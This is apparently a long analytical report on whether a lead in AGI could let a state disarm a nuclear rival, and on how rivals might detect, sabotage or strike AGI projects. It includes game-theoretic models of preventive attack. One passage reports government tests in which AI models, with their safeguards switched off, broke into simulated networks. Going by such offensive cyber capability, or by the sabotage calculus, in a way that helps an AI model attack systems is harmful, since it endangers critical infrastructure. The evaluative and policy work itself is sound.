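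The country leading in AGI could afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites would search the top 200 metres of the ocean in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow each submarine the satellites found. The leader would also station tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might cut deaths in a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make it easier for a president to order one. The United States is already working on radar satellites and on Golden Dome, a missile defence system partly based in space.

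However, Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look hard to reach. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of spending, and production for the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by at least two-thirds. Pimpale suggests they might, using the example of a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing. It can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because much of the price is design and testing. Such savings are plausible for electronics, but less so for fuel, metal and test flights.

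A tenfold saving would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. Reaching Pimpale's price of $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. These prices are illustrative, and an attacker that had already destroyed most of its rival's missiles would need fewer interceptors. But costs would have to change enormously before missile defence became cheaper than attack.

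### Why a disarming strike might stay out of reach

Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, objects that if people can credit a superintelligence with any ability the laws of physics allow, they can always invent a threat that no policy could meet. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do, and he puts a disarming first strike high on that list.

The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If it had even 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 37 percent. Backups could greatly improve those odds, as they do in airliners. But airlines learn from millions of flights, and a disarming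 strike would happen once, against an enemy working to make it fail. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The defender also has cheap ways to make its forces harder to find. It can build decoys, cover roads with netting, and play recordings of a submarine from an underwater loudspeaker. It can also choose patrol routes at random. Fearon points out that no AI could predict a coin toss made in a private room, because it would lack the necessary information about the coin. One of his colleagues suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

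Hacking the rival's command system looks easier than hunting submarines, but it would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them. States can also disconnect these systems from outside networks, and some have prepared for losing them altogether. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government has been destroyed. Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

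Perfect missile defence would not end the danger either, because bombs need not arrive by missile. Fearon asks why smugglers who bring huge quantities of drugs into the United States could not also bring in small nuclear devices. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields there. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel very long distances. Missile defence also remains extremely expensive. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

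### The limits of combining sensor data

Many fears that submarines and mobile launchers could be found assume that AI could combine weak signals from thousands of sensors into one clear picture. Edward Geist of RAND disputes this in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin (2025) gives Geist's two main reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

One problem is that the data may be wrong. An enemy can plant false reports, sensors can fail, and a decoy can look exactly like a launcher. To decide which data to ignore, an AI needs a theory of what the enemy is doing, and it cannot get that theory from the same doubtful data. If the theory is wrong, more sensors may only make the AI more confident in a false picture.

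The other reason comes from theoretical computer science. The same sensor readings usually fit many possible arrangements of enemy forces. More readings rule out some of these, but the computer has to check each new reading against all the others. In the worst case, this work grows faster than any realistic supply of computing power, and the answer could come too late to guide a strike.

Lin notes two ways around the mathematical problem. Real situations may be much easier than the worst case, and a nearly correct answer is often far quicker to compute than a perfect one. That may be enough for an ordinary battle, but not for a strike that fails if one submarine escapes. The hider can also try to make the search as hard as possible. Winter-Levy is not sure that the problem is beyond a very advanced AI. The argument about deception seems stronger than the one about computing time, because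 it holds however fast the computer is.

AI will also help states hide their forces. Geist's book discusses "fog-of-war machines", AI systems for deceiving an enemy, and Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar device among their possible superweapons. A state could use one to cover an attack or, equally, to protect its own missiles. The defender also knows its own forces, so it can test its deceptions against a realistic model of them, while the attacker has to guess what the deceptions are.

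### A wrestling match or an auction

Fearon compares intense conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger and more skilful side could win even if it cared less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose that an American president would accept a 1 percent risk of nuclear war to overthrow the Chinese government, and that China's leaders would accept 20 percent to stay in power. The president would have good reason to stop even if American drones won every battle.

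This is why North Korea can hold out against the United States and South Korea, even though their combined economic strength is, by Winter-Levy's count, about a thousand times its own. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any of his enemies care about removing him, and he can threaten their cities. He could still make the same threat if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

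Nuclear brinkmanship protects a laggard best when its survival is at stake. It protects the laggard less in a dispute over Taiwan, where both sides care a great deal and each might expect the other to give way. The protection also depends on how many of the laggard's weapons would survive a first strike. Most academic specialists think a few would be enough to deter an attack, but American policy has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AGI let an American president expect five warheads to land instead of 300, the president might accept more risk of war in a crisis. An AGI lead could therefore weaken China's position even if a disarming strike remained unsafe, and this is a more plausible danger than complete disarmament.

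### Whether the defender would have time

Fearon's countermeasures work only if the defender adopts them in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a rival might find a weakness in these submarines long before the navy could replace them.

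Something like this happened in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

A laggard could adopt some countermeasures quickly and without advanced AI. It could make more decoys, drive its launchers faster, or keep more submarines at sea. It would also see many of the leader's preparations, since nobody can hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Winter-Levy is more worried about a sudden improvement in software that analyses data the leader already collects. The laggard might not notice that its launchers had become easier to find, but the leader would be relying on a new and untested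 system to begin a nuclear war.

### Smaller gains on the battlefield

AGI might still transform conventional warfare, but *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that the gains would be smaller and slower than many people assume. War is competitive, so commanders learn to be unpredictable, and no plan beats every response. An AGI might find the best plan available, but that plan would still be risky. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 looks brilliant in hindsight, but the Allies could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner.

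AGI's speed might matter more than its cleverness, because a swarm of drones under its control could overwhelm a local defence before human commanders reacted. But in Ukraine each side has answered new drones with jamming and netting, and any weapon that works well becomes a priority target. Weisiger expects that an army using AGI would need a constant supply of replacements, so factory output would limit what it could do. Fearon adds that better targeting would probably help defenders more than attackers, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground.

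These are good reasons to doubt that a leader could win a major war in a week. They are weaker if AGI also runs the factories, because a leader that could replace its drones much faster than its rival could might eventually exhaust the defence. Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, because current AI systems sometimes fail at basic reasoning. Later systems may fail less often.

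### Evidence from 2026

The most alarming recent evidence concerns hacking. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in.

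Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, though a government with its own model could do the same.

Real attacks have changed less so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but they all exploit familiar kinds of weakness (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI is also helping defenders find and repair flaws at record speed. But a senior NCSC technologist thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers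 much more than defenders*).

All this makes a cyberweapon against power grids and hospitals more believable than it was in 2025. It is much weaker evidence that AI could disable a nuclear arsenal. A government can disconnect its nuclear command network and have experts watch it constantly. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and discovery might itself start a war.

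AI's progress in research supports Pimpale's side more clearly. AI agents already do much of the programming, and OpenAI's models have made discoveries in mathematics and physics, so AI could also be quick to design better sensors or interceptors. But developing a network for hunting submarines, unlike checking a proof, requires satellites, launches and years of trials at sea. Fearon expects delays between having an idea and using it, because engineers, manufacturers and armed forces must make thousands of decisions along the way. The evidence so far suggests that AI will speed up invention a great deal, but it does not show that a state could use those inventions to disarm another nuclear power.

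### Economic and cyber pressure

A state that leads in AGI might try to dominate a rival without conquering it. CNAS treats economic growth, influence over information and new military capabilities as separate ways AGI could bring power. If the leading state's economy grew much faster than China's, it could draw away China's customers and allies. That would be a serious loss, but it would not force Chinese leaders to give up power or territory. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has only limited influence over Moscow on the issues Moscow cares about most. Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

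Cyberattacks could cause more immediate harm. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement. But Weisiger notes that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try. If the country leading in AGI could black out Shanghai, it could punish China severely, but China could still threaten to respond with nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that new ways of hurting civilians from a distance would add little to the nuclear threat both countries already face.

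The leader would gain more from this kind of pressure in disputes over non-vital matters and against countries without nuclear weapons. It might win better trade terms or a local battle. In Fearon's example, China reaches AGI first and uses better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The AGI lead might then decide who controls Taiwan, even though neither great power could conquer the other.

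Economic strength could also become a nuclear threat later by funding the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes. A laggard might accept slower growth for a year or two but still worry about what its rival would build with the money over the next decade.

### What leaders believe

Fearon's argument is about whether a disarming strike would work. But leaders act on what they expect, as Mueller points out, so a false fear of disarmament could still cause an attack. Uncertainty about whether a strike would work could therefore restrain the state leading in AGI while alarming its rival. An American president would have to be almost certain of success before trying to destroy China's nuclear forces, whereas Chinese leaders might become frightened if they merely doubted that enough of those forces would survive.

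*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to their countries' survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis", and recalls that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Pimpale expects that, well before anyone has built a submarine-hunting network, worried states will enlarge their arsenals and prepare to launch at the first warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that states less sure of their second-strike forces seem more likely to use AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed.

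But a frightened state has options other than attack. After the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia worried about American defences and responded partly by developing Poseidon, which could go under them. The comparison is imperfect because missile defences improve slowly, giving Russia years to respond. Still, China could also add missiles, decoys and submarines, which would be much safer than bombing American data centres. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, while life under a rival's AGI is harder to picture and might be tolerable. Weisiger thinks preventive war over AGI is unlikely if policymakers understand how limited the military gains from AGI would be.

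Mueller advises the leading state to protect its AI industry, threaten retaliation, offer reassurance and avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington can control how AGI is described, since AI companies and their backers speak about it more loudly than the government does and can attract investment by making it sound overwhelming.

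## Technical assessment: could a rival see and stop an AGI project?

To sabotage a rival's AGI project, a government must find out roughly where the project is and how far it has got, then do damage that lasts long enough to matter. Both tasks were fairly easy with nuclear programmes, but would-be attackers still made large mistakes.

### What gives a project away

A country that wants a bomb has to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium in large, specialised plants. Inspectors can measure the product in kilograms, as they did in Iran. When the country tests its first bomb, the explosion shakes the ground and usually leaves radioactive traces, so other governments soon learn that the programme has succeeded. The date of a first test has been harder to predict, and American analysts got it wrong for both the Soviet Union and China.

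An AGI project leaves plenty of physical signs too. It needs data centres, a lot of electricity, cooling and many skilled people. American companies often announce where they are building. But nobody can tell from the outside of a data centre what the computers are doing. They might be answering customers' questions or training a model that could replace the company's researchers. Sarah Kreps contrasts nuclear systems, which were "visible, and countable", with code, which a developer can copy, hide or show selectively (Kreps and colleagues).

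AI Frontiers suggests that spying would be easier for China than for the United States, because American laboratories have weak security and an open society limits counterintelligence. American analysts can examine the many models that Chinese companies publish, but Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. However, Chinese agencies would have to follow at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites.

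### Progress without new buildings

Most proposals for monitoring a rival's AI rely on tracking chips, computing power and data centres. AI Frontiers objects that better algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much, and they need no new buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although the United States had been monitoring Chinese AI for years.

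Anthropic's own figures strengthen the objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, attributes more of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms than to extra computing power. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure.

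*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an idea of how far off estimates of training compute were. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that training one family of Claude models took about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and he halved that guess after Kaplan's disclosure. With cooling and other equipment, 25,000 such chips would draw a few tens of megawatts, which is normal for a commercial data centre.

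backslashN feared that this was bad news for any agreement based on monitoring large computing clusters, since a small unmonitored one might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous models need. Kaplan's figure covers most of Anthropic's models, and the strongest may have used more. Suppose that such a model first took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods then made training three times as efficient. The next developer would still need 10²⁶ operations, which is a large project.

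Discovering the better methods also takes a lot of computing, because researchers have to test many ideas that fail. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research computing to the power of 0.45. By this formula, a laboratory that doubled its computing but not its labour would speed up by about 37 percent. By observing large data centres, a rival can therefore still learn who is able to make rapid progress, but not who has made it.

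### A threshold that insiders cannot agree on

AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion, so MAIM's supporters would draw the line at an intelligence recursion instead. If security at most laboratories is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja think, China could spot one by reading researchers' messages to each other, without having to rely on satellite photographs.

This is a good answer to the problem of hidden algorithms, but stolen documents might be less conclusive than a spy would hope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was given a close look at Anthropic's work in October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.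 METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli allowed for growth in research computing and put the share below half. An analyst in Beijing with the same evidence would have the same trouble deciding how close Anthropic was to a recursion.

Technical measures do not draw a clear line either. OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it further. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but a spy who obtained only the loss figures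 would probably have ranked the two OpenAI models in the wrong order.

By late 2026 a rival could also learn a good deal from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both published their loss figures. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power.

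But companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic concedes that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because publishing that evidence might help other developers. A government running a secret crash programme would probably publish nothing.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A competent intelligence agency could still raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to superintelligence in any given year. The agency raises the alarm 90 percent of the time when the rival is close, and 10 percent of the time when it is not. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is only about 32 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the event is rare and the signs are unclear.

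AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which China buys large numbers of advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. The United States might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and start sabotaging Chinese projects. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and the United States would do nothing while China pulled ahead.

A state that fails to notice a rival's lead cannot resist it, and so accepts it by default. Peace in that case would be weak evidence of whether the state would have tolerated the lead had it known.

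Faster progress makes both mistakes more likely, because the laggard has less time to check its information. If a breakthrough seems near, the laggard must either wait for better evidence or attack without it. The leader can foresee such an attack and might strike first to protect its project. AI Frontiers also predicts that the leader will spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Spies looking for an early warning would be hard to distinguish from spies trying to steal the technology, so each side would become more suspicious whenever it caught one.

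Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, which is one reason they want inspections. But inspections do not help a government that must decide before inspectors arrive.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. The argument relies on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Kreps's example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when the two superpowers misread each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty is the main danger, governments might be safer getting through this period quickly, provided they can see roughly what their rivals are doing.

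Kreps also thinks AGI could reduce misunderstandings. A government considering a blockade, for example, might use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and where the crisis might lead. Rival states could run their own simulations but agree on common methods to make their forecasts easier to compare.

The nuclear example fits the argument only partly. The Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis both came after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, so the technology's arrival did not end the uncertainty. Kreps's argument also depends more on openness than on speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see one another's test results and computing use, and acknowledges that a state that opens up could lose out to a secretive one. Without openness, a faster race would only leave less time to correct mistakes.

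Miles Brundage, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. By 2025 AI companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas in 2023 they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage expected AI to do nearly all valuable computer work by the end of 2027, while Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Kreps's estimate already looks much too long. Progress has been fast, as Kreps wanted, but it has brought only some of the openness that was supposed to make it safe.

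### What an attacker would have to destroy

An AI project consists of computers, software, and people who know how to improve the software. The computers are the easiest part to find, but a laboratory can protect the most valuable software by copying it. Training mainly produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, fits on a portable drive. A laboratory can therefore keep copies of its best model in several cities, whereas Iran could bury its enriched uranium but not duplicate it.

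Keeping more copies of a model helps protect a laboratory against sabotage but also gives spies more opportunities to steal it, and an American laboratory has to worry about both. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

A laggard might have only a few targets if it feared one company's training run, but it would have far more if it feared American AI in general. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point to cloud computing and to methods of training one model across several places.

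### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran has already attacked large commercial data centres. In early March 2026, at the start of its second war with the United States and Israel, its drones hit sites run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. In July they claimed a cruise missile attack on Amazon's main site in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

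AWS divides each region into zones so that a failure in one does not stop the others. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that it has limits when an enemy damages several sites in the same region. In September, six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) also reported that AWS could not restart several of the damaged sites.

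Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. An AI laboratory with copies of its model elsewhere could recover it the same way. Replacing the computers would be harder, because training needs thousands of closely connected chips and spare capacity is scarce.

Six months is a poor guide to how long an American laboratory would take to recover. AWS was working in a war zone, where Iran may have attacked again, and it could serve many customers from other regions in the meantime. A government racing for AGI would probably spend far more to rebuild quickly, but it might also face further attacks.

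Iran's strikes in the Gulf weaken the idea that no state would bomb civilian computers. However, Iran was at war with the United States, and it hit an American company's property in other countries. China might see the strikes as a precedent if it were fighting over Taiwan, but they are weak evidence of what it would do in peacetime.

### How long a setback would last

Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of what a larger attack might achieve. Suppose an attacker destroys half of a laboratory's research computing, and replacing it takes a year. If people do all the research, progress slows by about 27 percent and the laboratory loses roughly three months. If AI systems do all the research, and the attack halves the number the laboratory can run, progress slows by half and the laboratory loses six months.

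By this estimate, a laboratory becomes more vulnerable to attack as AI takes over its research. The intelligence recursion that would most frighten a rival that is behind is also the activity that depends most on data centres. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal to tie the threat of sabotage to a recursion. Even then, the attacker would have to destroy half the computing power to cause the six-month delay that Delaney used in estimating China's chances. The formula is a simple model and may be badly wrong about such a sudden loss.

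A large developer could probably afford to rebuild after an attack. Amazon alone planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, according to Haranas, and one of its new data centre campuses in Louisiana will cost $6 billion. It would be harder to replace advanced chips quickly, especially if the attacker could also interrupt their supply.

An attack would achieve less if the leader had already discovered better training methods, because a laboratory that lost its largest site might still be able to use them to train its next model at a smaller site. As with nuclear programmes, the laggard would therefore do best to attack early, but that is when it has the least evidence that an attack is necessary.

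Covert sabotage might delay the leader longer than a bombing would if nobody noticed it for months. As with Stuxnet, the victim could waste a lot of effort on a system that seemed to be working normally. But the developers would eventually test the model and could go back to an earlier copy. The attacker would also have trouble finding out how much harm it had done.

### Hardening, burial and dispersal

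The leader could respond by making its data centres harder to destroy, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that burying them would be practical. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a one-gigawatt site has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat, which is difficult to do underground or to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate the cost of burial. A leader only months ahead could also lose its lead during construction.

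Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military project might still build underground. Kaplan's figures make this more plausible than it looked in 2025. A site that draws a few tens of megawatts produces far less heat than a gigawatt campus and may be large enough to train a strong model. But it could not support all the experiments that go into designing one, so the leader would probably have to leave much of its research above ground.

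Spreading the project across several sites avoids some of the construction, and the leader would not lose the whole project if one building were destroyed. But computers training a single model exchange data constantly, so slow connections between distant sites leave them idle some of the time. More sites also require more staff and give spies more places to get in.

Some of MAIM's defenders would rather keep AI projects vulnerable. One of them, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states might agree to centralise their computing and leave it unhardened, so that each could still stop the other. An American government seems unlikely to ask companies to do that after the Gulf strikes. But if the leader hides and hardens its projects, the laggard will find it more difficult to judge whether they are dangerous, and may assume that they are.

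### Why mutual sabotage might not hold

Wildeford and Delaney conclude that mutual sabotage probably would not produce a stable balance. Sabotage lacks the near-certainty of nuclear retaliation, so the leader may treat the threat as a bluff. Even a president who took it seriously might refuse to slow down, because voters could see slowing down as giving in to blackmail.

They describe another strategy, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any attack, harden its AI projects, and keep China guessing about how advanced the projects are and where to strike. They admit this is risky, but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would also leave open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which is what China would fear.

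Their argument is a convincing objection to relying on sabotage as a deterrent, but a lagging state that only wanted time to catch up might still attempt sabotage. It might also act sooner if it saw the leader moving its projects underground. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

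An AGI project is in some ways easier to find than a bomb programme, but its progress is harder to judge, and the leader can preserve more of its work after an attack.

| | Nuclear weapons programme | AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Specialised plants and material that inspectors can measure, though American analysts watched the wrong Chinese plant in 1964 | Large data centres are easy to find, but better algorithms need no new buildings |
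| Thresholds | Other countries can usually detect a test explosion | No agreed line; METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much AI is speeding up research |
| Dispersal | Iraq and Syria concentrated their programmes; Iran spread its out and buried part of it | Many companies and sites, but frontier research still needs large computing clusters |
| Recovery | From months for a damaged plant to years for a whole programme | Perhaps a year to replace lost computing, with research continuing more slowly in the meantime |
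| Copying | Spies can steal a design, but the state still needs fissile material | A thief can copy a finished model, but still needs computers to run it |

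## Formal models of the choice between tolerating and attacking

A state that is behind but could find and damage its rival's AGI project would still have to decide whether to do it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, cannot predict that decision, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into the models. It can show which beliefs would lead a government to attack or hold back, and sometimes the answer depends on an assumption that looks harmless.

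### Why a sudden loss of power can make war rational

An example with invented numbers illustrates the commitment problem in Fearon's model. Two states are dividing disputed goods worth 1 unit a year, and each year counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so the goods are worth 10 units in total. The declining state would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20 percent chance from next year on. War would cost the declining state 1 unit, and the winner would keep all the goods.

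If the declining state fights now, it can expect 4 units, which is half of the 10 units minus 1 for the cost of the war. If it waits, its rival can give it at most all of this year's goods, worth 1 unit. A war next year would bring it only 1 unit (a fifth of the 10, minus the same cost), so its rival will then offer no more than that, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.9 units, so the declining state attacks. Both states would have done at least as well by splitting the goods evenly for ever, but the rising state would have no reason to honour that deal after the first year.

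The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50 to 20 percent over six years, at 5 points a year. The rising state could keep the peace by handing over 85 percent of the goods in the first year and less in each year after that. If the whole fall came in a single year, no offer would be large enough. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a sudden intelligence recursion, while Mazarr expects many small steps, so their disagreement is also about the risk of war.

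Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general version that allows for what war destroys. Fighting permanently destroys a share d of the disputed goods, and the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by an amount Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 10 percent of the goods, a fall of a little over 11 points is enough. If it would destroy 25 percent, the fall has to exceed 33 points. At 50 percent it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

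A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than half of whatever they were fighting over, so in Powell's model no shift in power, however large, would make all-out war rational. Sabotage destroys far less. If it destroys 1 percent (d = 0.01), a shift in power of just over 1 percentage point is enough to make it rational, so a state that is behind could sensibly rule out war and still corrupt its rival's training run.

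But sabotage also achieves less than the wars in these models, because it only postpones the shift, while the winner of a war locks in its gains for good. In the first example, keeping a 50 percent chance of winning instead of a 20 percent chance is worth roughly 0.3 units if it lasts a year and 3 units if it lasts for ever. The laggard should therefore risk much less for a delay than for a final settlement, unless it can use the delay to catch up.

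Powell also found that the advantage of striking first works like a shift in power. A state that negotiates becomes weaker because it gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose that each side would win 60 percent of the time if it struck first and 40 percent if its rival did. War is then hard to avoid if it would destroy less than a sixth of the goods. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, European leaders who greatly overrated the advantage of attacking did not conclude that war was inevitable, perhaps because they had already lived at peace with the same weapons.

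### Ways out, and a problem of hidden strength

The declining state also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms. If it could, the rising state could not exploit its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to attack this year. A nuclear arsenal comes close to providing that commitment. If China could still destroy American cities after the United States had built AGI, an American president could not force large concessions from it, and power would shift less than the gap in technology suggested.

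The two states could also bargain over the source of the new power by agreeing to slow it down or share it. But a concession of this kind also changes the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press them for more. The Soviet Union attacked that winter.

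Fearon later found, in work that Powell summarises, that states fall into this trap only when even the smallest possible concession makes a large difference to who would win. States that can trade power in small enough pieces need never fight over it. An AI leader could make small concessions by selling chips by the thousand or renting out access to a model by the hour, but it could not share a model's weights piece by piece, because half of them would be useless.

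All this assumes that both sides agree about who is stronger. Fearon's other explanation for war is that they often disagree and cannot resolve the disagreement by talking. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians did not believe it would dare to attack. Japan could hardly correct them, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and explaining its war plan in detail might have ruined the plan.

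A laggard with a secret way into the leader's computers has the same difficulty. Revealing it would prove that the threat of sabotage was real, but the leader would then close it. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on the leader believing the threat beforehand. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the approach of superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous. That seems right for open war, since better spying would not make the leader's promises any more binding. For sabotage, hidden strength may matter just as much, because a laggard that cannot convince the leader of its threat may have to carry it out.

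### When would an attack pay? A worked example

Fearon and Powell are mainly concerned with outright war. A government thinking about a strike on data centres faces a narrower choice, which a simple inequality can represent. The laggard attacks when

s × q × L > c + r × W

Here q is the chance that the rival's project would give it a decisive advantage, and L is the laggard's loss if that happens. An attack removes a share s of that danger. The direct cost of attacking is c, the chance that the attack starts a major war is r, and the loss from such a war is W. The numbers below are illustrative and start from the assumption that the laggard fears dominance as much as it fears a major war.

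| | Open strike | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the danger removed (s) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Direct cost (c) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a major war (r) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Loss from a major war (W) | 100 | 100 |
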